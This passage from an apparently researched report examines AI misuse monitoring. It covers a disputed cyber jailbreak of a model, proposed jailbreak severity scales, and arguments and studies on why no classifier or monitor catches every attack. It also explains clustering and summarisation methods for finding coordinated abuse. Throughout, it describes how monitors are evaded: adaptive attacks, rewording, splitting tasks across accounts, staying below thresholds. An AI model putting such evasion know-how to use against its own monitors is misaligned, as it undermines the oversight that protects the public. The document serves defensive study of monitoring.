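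*U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that the White House was also worried about China's access to the model. According to Fortune, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that officials had raised this concern with the company.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in the report were available elsewhere, but not what else the technique could have produced, since Amazon's researchers may have stopped at easy examples. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no attempt to use it on harder targets. Anthropic also classes exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block, yet the model wrote an exploit demonstration for Amazon. Anthropic responds that this demonstration was routine.

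A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident". The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. This complaint is about Anthropic's conduct, so it could be fair even if the bypass was trivial. But it is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic source's account of a 90-minute deadline and no details, and CNAS notes that Anthropic at one point described the evidence as only verbal.

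Judging by the published evidence, the outputs were probably of little use to an attacker, and cutting off every user looks disproportionate. But few outsiders could check this. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

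### A severity scale for people to apply

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

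Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 means that the model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
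- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless exercise like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

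People may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely works. They might also raise it because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unsolved one. The rule is presumably meant to stop a company from talking down an inconvenient result, but it applies only after someone has scored the axes, and a generous judgement about capability gain can bring the whole result to zero.

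Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show that capability gain depends on what other available tools can do. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it.

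On this scale, the dispute over Amazon's report is about the first axis, capability gain. If weaker models can do everything the bypass allowed, the gain is 0 and so is the level. If the technique could have reached abilities that only Mythos has, the gain may be high. To find out, someone has to run the other models, try the technique on harder targets, and judge whether the results would help an expert. A classifier that scores single exchanges can't do this because it has no information about what competing products can do or who else knows the technique.

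The scale therefore helps people decide which jailbreaks to deal with first. For the most severe ones, Anthropic promises to start temporary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

The proposal scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore scores lower if a rival's equally capable model is easy to break, even though Fable 5 is no safer. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models also has an interest in the result. Techzine saw the proposal as an attempt by Anthropic to write rules for the whole industry.

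CNAS instead wants two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce each attack and test it on models from across the industry. Its four axes resemble Anthropic's, but one of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out alone. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for this.

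### Outside reports since July

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme to collect reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, called this a big change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks and noted that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded them.

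Anthropic's separate biology bounty rewards new universal jailbreaks, according to the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, so a programme like that would probably not cover a narrow bypass such as Amazon's. The cyber programme invites reports of any potential jailbreak of Fable 5, but its announcement does not mention payments.

Outside reports can be wrong too, so people have to check them. In June a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by a different method. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content.

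In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the severity scale as an early draft. By then an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had taken up the idea and released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. *Explained* (Kumari) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The framework has four components similar to Anthropic's axes, each scored from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December, and nobody is meant to rely on the ratings yet.

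Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2, so the classifier behind the 99% figure may have changed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same there as in the draft scale, the statement does not rule out that someone had found a jailbreak at CJS-3 or below.

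## Why no automated monitor is known to catch every new attack

Red-teamers found at least one serious way past each of the four classifier designs that Anthropic compared, and Amazon's researchers found a gap in the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Better engineering might close such gaps, or there might be a limit that no engineering can remove. The five main arguments for a limit concern undecidability, computing power, learning, the order in which attackers and defenders move, and missing context. Some are theorems whose conditions real systems may not meet, while others rest on measurements or on what people mean by "harmful".

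All five are about monitors that also let harmless requests through, since blocking everything would stop every attack.

### Undecidability

The oldest argument comes from research on computer viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Some years earlier, Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had asked whether any procedure could examine a program and always determine correctly whether it is a virus. He assumed that one existed and derived a contradiction:

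1. Suppose a procedure D takes any program and always gives the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Someone writes a program C that contains D and runs it on C itself.
3. C infects other programs if D answers "not a virus", and infects nothing if D answers "virus".
4. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", C infects other programs, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

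Since D fails on C, no such procedure can exist. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. The proof doesn't show how often a detector would be wrong in practice. Cohen pointed out that every virus can be detected by some scheme, but that no scheme detects them all.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied a related result, Rice's theorem, to language models. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Since language models write programs, no filter can decide for every program a model might write whether its behaviour is acceptable. This limit doesn't apply to a filter that looks only for fixed words or patterns, because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

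The preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some procedure can decide, for any text, whether the policy forbids it. If no such procedure exists, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts, because a filter with only finitely many mistakes could be corrected with a list of exceptions. The corrected filter would then judge every text correctly, which no procedure can do.

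Real models have a maximum output length, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The number of possible outputs is finite, and a table giving the right verdict for each would be a perfect filter. But nobody could build the table, because a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of just 100 tokens. Amer and colleagues also show that, for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the right filter for every length.

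Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument that does cover texts of limited length. If the model can write its answers in a code, and the filter cannot determine which codes the user can undo, any innocent-looking text might be a harmful one in disguise. A filter that must block a text whenever this is possible has to block everything or nothing. That standard is very demanding. A paragraph about pruning roses could be a coded recipe for a poison, but it almost certainly isn't, and an operator can tolerate errors that unlikely. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the result does not apply to filters that examine prompts and answers together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

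Undecidability also sets no minimum on the average error rate. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but a monitor could still almost never make a mistake. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any pattern of use, some finite list of texts covers all but, say, one in a million outputs. A filter that passed only the permitted texts on that list would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block fewer than one output in a million.

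A monitor that can observe and stop every action of a running program can exactly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. It doesn't have to predict anything, only recognise a banned action when the program is about to take it. In a chemical plant, for example, a monitor could hold every command to open a particular valve until a person approves it. The guarantee covers only the actions on the list, and it doesn't help when the harm comes from giving someone a text, because the monitor then has to judge the text before delivery.

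### Limits on computing power

A problem that is solvable in principle may still take too much computation. Spinellis, a computer scientist, showed that this is true of recognising viruses that change as they spread, even when their length is limited. He designed a self-copying program that tries one possible solution to a logic puzzle in each generation and records whether any has worked. To work out whether a certain later version can descend from the original, a detector has to work out whether the puzzle has a solution. Such puzzles are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

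But Spinellis also described a fast detector that would be good enough. It would flag every program of the same general shape, including some that could not be real descendants, but users would probably tolerate the false alarms. In his example, the difficulty comes from requiring the detector to make no errors.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a filter that does much less computation than a language model cannot always recognise the prompts that lead the model to harmful answers, even if the filter is allowed some errors. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996, but its security rests on an unproven assumption.

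If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some language model and some source of harmful prompts such that no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The theorem guarantees only that some such model exists. Ball and colleagues constructed one for the proof and admit its behaviour may be contrived, so the result doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT has this weakness. It is still a reason for caution because, as they argue, weaknesses that look artificial have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for instance, thieves took over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

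They also prove a result about filters on answers. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter does more computation than the model. However, they choose the standard of harm to fit the proof, and the filter can't consult it. The result is most relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to judge, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

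Both results concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't cover Anthropic's linear probe, which uses Claude's activations. The result about fast prompt filters also doesn't cover self-assessment, in which Claude judges the conversation. Ball and colleagues object that if a filter is as powerful as the model, someone has to make sure the filter is trustworthy.

### Learning from familiar examples

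The usual mathematical guarantee for a classifier assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as its training examples, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. A novel attack violates this assumption by definition, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, though the classifier may still catch it.

One possible remedy is a second detector that recognises unfamiliar inputs and sends them to a person. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a detector of this kind can be learned at all. The trainer has examples of familiar data only, and then has to deal with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data. The detector's error on the mixture is

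*R* = (1 − *α*)*R*ᵢₙ + *αR*ₒᵤₜ

- *α* is the share of unfamiliar items in the mixture.
- *R*ᵢₙ is the error rate on familiar items.
- *R*ₒᵤₜ is the error rate on unfamiliar items.

Detection is learnable if some training method's expected error approaches the lowest achievable value as the number of examples grows. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

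A detector trained only on ordinary prompts can fail when novel attacks resemble those prompts. Suppose that 10% of ordinary prompts are translation requests and that novel attacks make up half of the prompts the detector must classify. If no attack looks like a translation request, the best detector lets all such requests through. If every attack looks like one, the best detector flags them all. The training examples are the same in both cases because they contain only ordinary prompts, so any rule learned from them will be wrong in at least one case.

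Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a detector can fail to learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar data even when the two don't overlap and the trainer can collect as many examples as needed. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. If every unfamiliar item lies at least a fixed distance from all the familiar ones, a detector can accept only what is close to its examples, and its error will shrink as it gets more of them. They found that detection is also learnable for images whose subject and style differ clearly from those in the training set. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

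The favourable conditions may not hold for attacks on language models, because an attacker can reword a request until it resembles ordinary ones, whereas nobody disguises a photograph of a shoe as one of a dog. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar prompts would probably flag mostly harmless ones, since people constantly ask about new products, films and slang.

Measurements fit this picture. For example, the accuracy of the guardrail model Qwen3Guard-8B fell steeply on new prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that compares prompts and answers with a growing store of known jailbreaks. With an empty store, the system detected 3.3% of attacks. After processing an average of 90 attack prompts, it detected 80%. It learned from attacks that its check on prompts missed but its check on answers caught.

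The system therefore did not learn from any attack that passed both checks. Even with a full store, it missed 30% of one type of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that the researchers chose for its weak built-in protection.

### The attacker moves second

An operator must deploy a monitor before anyone can attack it, so attackers can study its responses and change their approach. Cohen recognised this problem with virus detectors that raise an alarm when suspicious activity exceeds a certain level. Someone who knows the level can write a virus that stays below it.

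*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how attacks adapted to each of twelve published defences got past them all. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of them.

This pattern has been measured but not proved to hold in every case. Moving second gives the attacker information, but it doesn't guarantee that a successful attack exists. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and they tested whether they could break each defence, not how hard it would be. Their result still shows that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security.

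The preprint *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant will process. One detector, which looks for word sequences similar to those in known attacks, caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the 20 once the attacker took account of how the detector compares words.

Good average performance therefore says little about losses from deliberate attacks. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower bound:

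expected loss per exchange ≥ *ασλ*

- *α* here is the probability that an exchange comes from an attacker.
- *σ* is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the monitor.
- *λ* is the least damage that such an output causes.

A service might handle 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them from attackers, so *α* is 0.00001. If half of those attacks succeed and each success does at least $10,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least 5 cents per exchange, or $500,000 a day. The monitor's accuracy on the other exchanges does not change this figure.

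Defenders can also respond to new attacks, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's classifier, and people who attack a live service usually can't inspect its classifiers directly. Over many rounds of attack and repair, either side may gain an advantage. But a repair comes too late if the attacker needed only one dangerous answer and already has it.

### Missing context

A nurse and a poisoner may both ask what dose of a common medicine is fatal. If 1,000 people send the same question and two of them intend harm, a monitor that uses only the text has to treat all 1,000 alike. It either misses two harmful requests or blocks 998 harmless ones. More training data or computing power would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups. This argument is conceptual and assumes that a request is harmful because of what the user intends.

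Virus researchers faced a similar difficulty. Cohen noted that viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. He also noted that a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, is a virus by his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Spinellis cites a later proof by Cohen that any finite sequence of symbols is a virus for some machine. Whether a program is a virus therefore depends on both its text and the machine that runs it.

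A monitor can also lack context because a user spreads a task over several conversations. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone can request harmless pieces separately and combine them into something harmful. A filter that examines one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination. This method only works if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how they fit together.

An operator can avoid much of the problem by defining harm by content alone. Anthropic's rules on chemical weapons forbid certain information whoever asks for it, so the monitor can apply them without evidence of the user's intentions. The rules also deny that information to researchers with good reasons for asking. Similar rules for medicines or software flaws would deny information to many more people with good reasons.

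The other option is to supply the missing context, such as earlier conversations, the account's history or proof of the user's profession. Glukhov and colleagues recommend methods from computer security, such as giving trusted and untrusted users different access. Human reviewers also need this context, because a person who sees only the question about the medicine cannot tell the nurse from the poisoner any better than a classifier can.

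### Raising the cost of an attack

Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "Impossible doesn't mean hopeless". A monitor with gaps is still useful if finding one takes more time, skill or money than most attackers have. The theorems about perfect monitors give very little indication of how hard gaps are to find, so the evidence has to come from tests.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

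The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, attributed such gains to companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. On one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours. The speaker added that robustness varies a lot between subjects, so this figure does not measure the model's overall protection.

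More recently, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. This can't be compared directly with the earlier times, because the subject was different and the article does not describe the method as universal. Six hours of expert work would put off a casual user, but probably not a well-organised criminal group.

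Automation may also reduce the expert time needed to find new attacks. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's automated attacker has proved much faster than human red-teamers. Once someone has built such a tool, expert hours matter less than the cost of computing and the number of attempts the service allows.

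Limiting the number of attempts can make attacks much harder. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. An attacker who can keep trying has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000. If the operator bans an account after five failed attempts, the attacker will need about 200 accounts on average. The limit works only if the monitor flags the failures and new accounts are hard to obtain. Anthropic bans millions of accounts, which suggests that new ones are often easy to obtain.

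Adding monitors can also make attacks harder. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for the attacks that both miss, so a second monitor helps most when it relies on a different kind of evidence from the first.

In a preprint, Munirathinam argues that defences hold up better when they rely on signals an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where a text came from or whether several models disagree about it. One tool in the preprint keeps a record of suspicious attempts from each source. In a test, ten attempts scored too low to be blocked, but the record of them led the tool to block a later attempt that scored even lower. An attacker can't escape this record just by rewording a prompt, and would need a new account or address.

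Another of Munirathinam's tests suggests that layering detectors may help, but the evidence is weak. A detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style caught every attack until the attacker adapted to it, and then caught none. The full set of detectors still caught all 20 adapted attacks, but the attacker had designed those attacks to evade only the style detector. Even if the 20 were a fair sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

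### None known and none possible

The evidence that no perfect monitor is known is much stronger than the evidence for the stronger claim that none is possible. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and Nasr and colleagues broke or seriously weakened all twelve of the defences they chose. The sharp drops in accuracy on unfamiliar prompts are further evidence that known monitors are imperfect. But all of these results are about existing monitors, and a future one could do better.

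The other arguments show that some monitors are impossible, but only under particular conditions. Undecidability rules out a perfect judge of program behaviour if programs can have any length. Ball and colleagues' theorem rules out a fast and reliable prompt filter for some models, if time-lock puzzles exist. The learning results rule out a detector of unfamiliar data that works for every kind of data. And no monitor can judge perfectly from the text alone when people with different intentions can write the same words. This last argument probably matters most for an ordinary chat service, since it doesn't depend on texts of unlimited length or on cryptography.

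None of this rules out a perfect monitor for a particular service whose answers have a maximum length and whose rules define harm by content. But ordinary testing could not show that someone had built one, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Amer and colleagues therefore advise against rules that a system must "never" produce a kind of output defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend that a policy state which errors it tolerates, how often, under what use and against which attackers, and who reviews the monitor's mistakes.

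## Clustering conversations to find misuse no classifier was trained on

A provider can look for misuse it hasn't defined by grouping similar conversations and having people read a description of each group. Unlike training a classifier, this doesn't require anyone to list the harms beforehand, but someone still has to notice that a group looks suspicious. Providers can also look for such misuse by reading random unflagged conversations or scoring live requests for novelty, but with clustering, a single description can cover hundreds of conversations.

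### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic had built for this. It has five steps:

1. Extract features. A program counts the messages in each conversation, and a language model identifies the language and writes a short summary of what the user wanted. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out personal details.
2. Group the summaries. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and sorts the embeddings into groups.
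3. Label the groups. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description, again without personal details.
4. Arrange the groups. A model places thousands of small groups under broader headings.
5. Read the groups. An analyst browses them on a map or a tree, and can colour them by size, growth or average safety score.

The sorting method, k-means, starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

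Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of summary *i*, and *c*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of the group that contains it. Every conversation ends up in a group, even if it resembles no other conversation.

The clusters depend on what each conversation's summary describes. If it describes the topic, requests for the same kind of fraud end up together however people word them. If it describes the style of prompting, conversations that use the same jailbreak end up together whatever they ask for. Clustering can therefore reveal both new subjects and new forms of attack, but only if the analyst has chosen a suitable feature to summarize.

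Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, nearly all of it for the summaries. At that price, ten million conversations would cost about $4,900.

In ordinary use, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of whether private information can leak from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. A model then removes any group whose description still contains private information. Anthropic turns off both protections for safety investigations, since a handful of accounts may be what an investigator is looking for. A few authorised staff can then trace the results to individual users.

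### Accuracy tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations about 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs, it matched 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the model's tendency to avoid such material and partly to overlap between the topics.

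The 84% figure is more relevant to finding misuse, but even that test gave Clio the list of correct topics, so it doesn't show how often an analyst would notice a harm that nobody had named.

Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left some subjects out. The summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, but this helps only if the model identifies them as harmful. In a separate check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in the group Clio had put them in.

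### Abuse spread across many accounts

In one large group, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated network, and banned it. A classifier that scores one conversation at a time could hardly have caught this without also flagging ordinary marketers.

Another group consisted of sexually explicit role-play from many accounts using the same elaborate prompt structure. Investigators also used Clio to find several accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban users for appearing in a Clio group, since some of them may be innocent. Authorised reviewers read the conversations first.

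Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's classifiers. A language model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but some groups had high concern scores and few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for instance, and flagged only 31% of one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

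This comparison assumes the model's concern scores are correct. In a check of 200 conversations, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of harmfulness. But like the test of Anthropic's self-assessment, the comparison can't reveal harms that both monitors miss, though an analyst might still find the title of a group of such conversations odd.

Anthropic ran Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections and after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. The published examples are therefore better evidence that clustering finds known kinds of rule-breaking that monitors have missed than that it finds harms nobody had anticipated.

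### Summaries of summaries

When Claude operates a computer, a request to click a button on a website may come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's method for telling the two apart.

A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user intended and what happened in the real world. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report can reveal behavior that means little in a single interaction but more when repeated, such as one user clicking on 300 advertisements.

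The report includes a harm rating, which determines whether a person should review it, and cites representative interactions. If the reviewer agrees that the pattern looks like a violation, they read those interactions and a random sample of others to check the model's choice of examples.

The model's instructions list known harms and also require it to flag anything else overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. This shows that the method can catch harms beyond those listed, although explosives are a familiar danger that the model's training data would already have covered.

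Staff rated 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on overall patterns highly reliable, but they give no comparable figure for them and admit that their quality is harder to measure. The method had also faced little serious misuse by then. Apart from known red-teamers, the worst behaviour they had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

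Clio compares many users, while hierarchical summarisation usually examines one user in depth. Someone who splits a task across several accounts may therefore go undetected in the per-user reports.

### GTG-1002: a ten-day investigation

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

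Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says it detected the attack because it was sustained, with Claude carrying out several operations per second at peak times, far faster than any human operator could. It doesn't say which monitor flagged the attack, or whether Clio or hierarchical summarisation contributed.

Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, using Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. During that time they banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. They also confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded before the operation was detected.

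Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. It also began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier and developing new ways to investigate large operations spread across many accounts. Anthropic published no test of whether the improved classifiers would have caught the campaign sooner.

Less experienced attackers have since adopted similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, used the same operating model. The report covers only selected cases that Anthropic found, so it doesn't indicate what share of such attacks the company catches.

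### Coordinated accounts in 2026

The largest published cases of harm visible only across many conversations involve distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless by itself, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, the pattern indicates that someone is collecting training data.

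Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Besides the text of the prompts, it used evidence such as the shared payment methods and coordinated request times of the accounts it linked to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't easily check the attributions because Anthropic, which competes with these companies, has not published the underlying data.

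In February, Anthropic said it had built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. Between May and July, it still observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The company now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all together. Even when a provider recognises a pattern, it may answer many millions of requests before it can stop the people responsible.

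OpenAI also investigates groups of accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions with a model. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. A cluster here is a set of linked accounts, which investigators may find without grouping any texts.

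Some malicious operations use several companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each provider may have only part of the evidence. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, which may help them connect their evidence.

### Attacks that form no cluster

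Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. Suppose an analyst runs it on a random 10% of one day's ten million conversations. A new jailbreak used in 400 conversations would appear about 40 times in the sample. That might form a noticeable group, but a minimum group size of 50 would hide it. An attacker who needed only five conversations would have a 59% chance of being absent from the sample.

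Even if one of the five appeared, k-means would place it in the nearest group, perhaps among hundreds of chemistry questions from students, and the group's title would describe those questions. The summary might also omit the quantity or choice of ingredient that would have alarmed a specialist.

Keeping a record for each user may help reveal dangerous projects that are too small to form a large cluster. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that collects relevant evidence from a user's separate sessions, even when they are far apart in time, and combines it into a compact file for a monitor to judge. But the record is tied to a user ID, so someone who opens a new account starts with an empty one.

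### Grouping conversations as they happen

Clio analyses stored conversations, so users already have the answers by the time an analyst reads the groups. Regrouping everything whenever a new request arrives would be too slow, because the work grows with the square of the number of stored conversations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid this by comparing each new request only with the centres of existing groups:

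*j*\* = arg maxⱼ ⟨*e*ₜ, *c*ⱼ⟩

- *e*ₜ is the embedding of the new request and its context.
- *c*ⱼ is the centre of group *j*.
- ⟨*e*ₜ, *c*ⱼ⟩ is their inner product, which measures how similar they are.
- *j*\* is the most similar group.

Each request joins the group it matches best, or starts a new group if that match falls below a set similarity. An ordinary monitor also gives each request a suspicion score, and the system adds up the highest scores in the group. When the total reaches a set limit, a language model reads the suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. Suppose the limit is 2 and four accounts each send a related request that scores 0.55. None of the requests would trigger a monitor with a threshold of 0.8, but their total of 2.2 would trigger the joint check.

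Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic containing cyberattacks split among several accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate. It also caught attacks about 30% sooner and caused almost no extra delay for about 99% of requests. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests, so some earlier requests may have succeeded.

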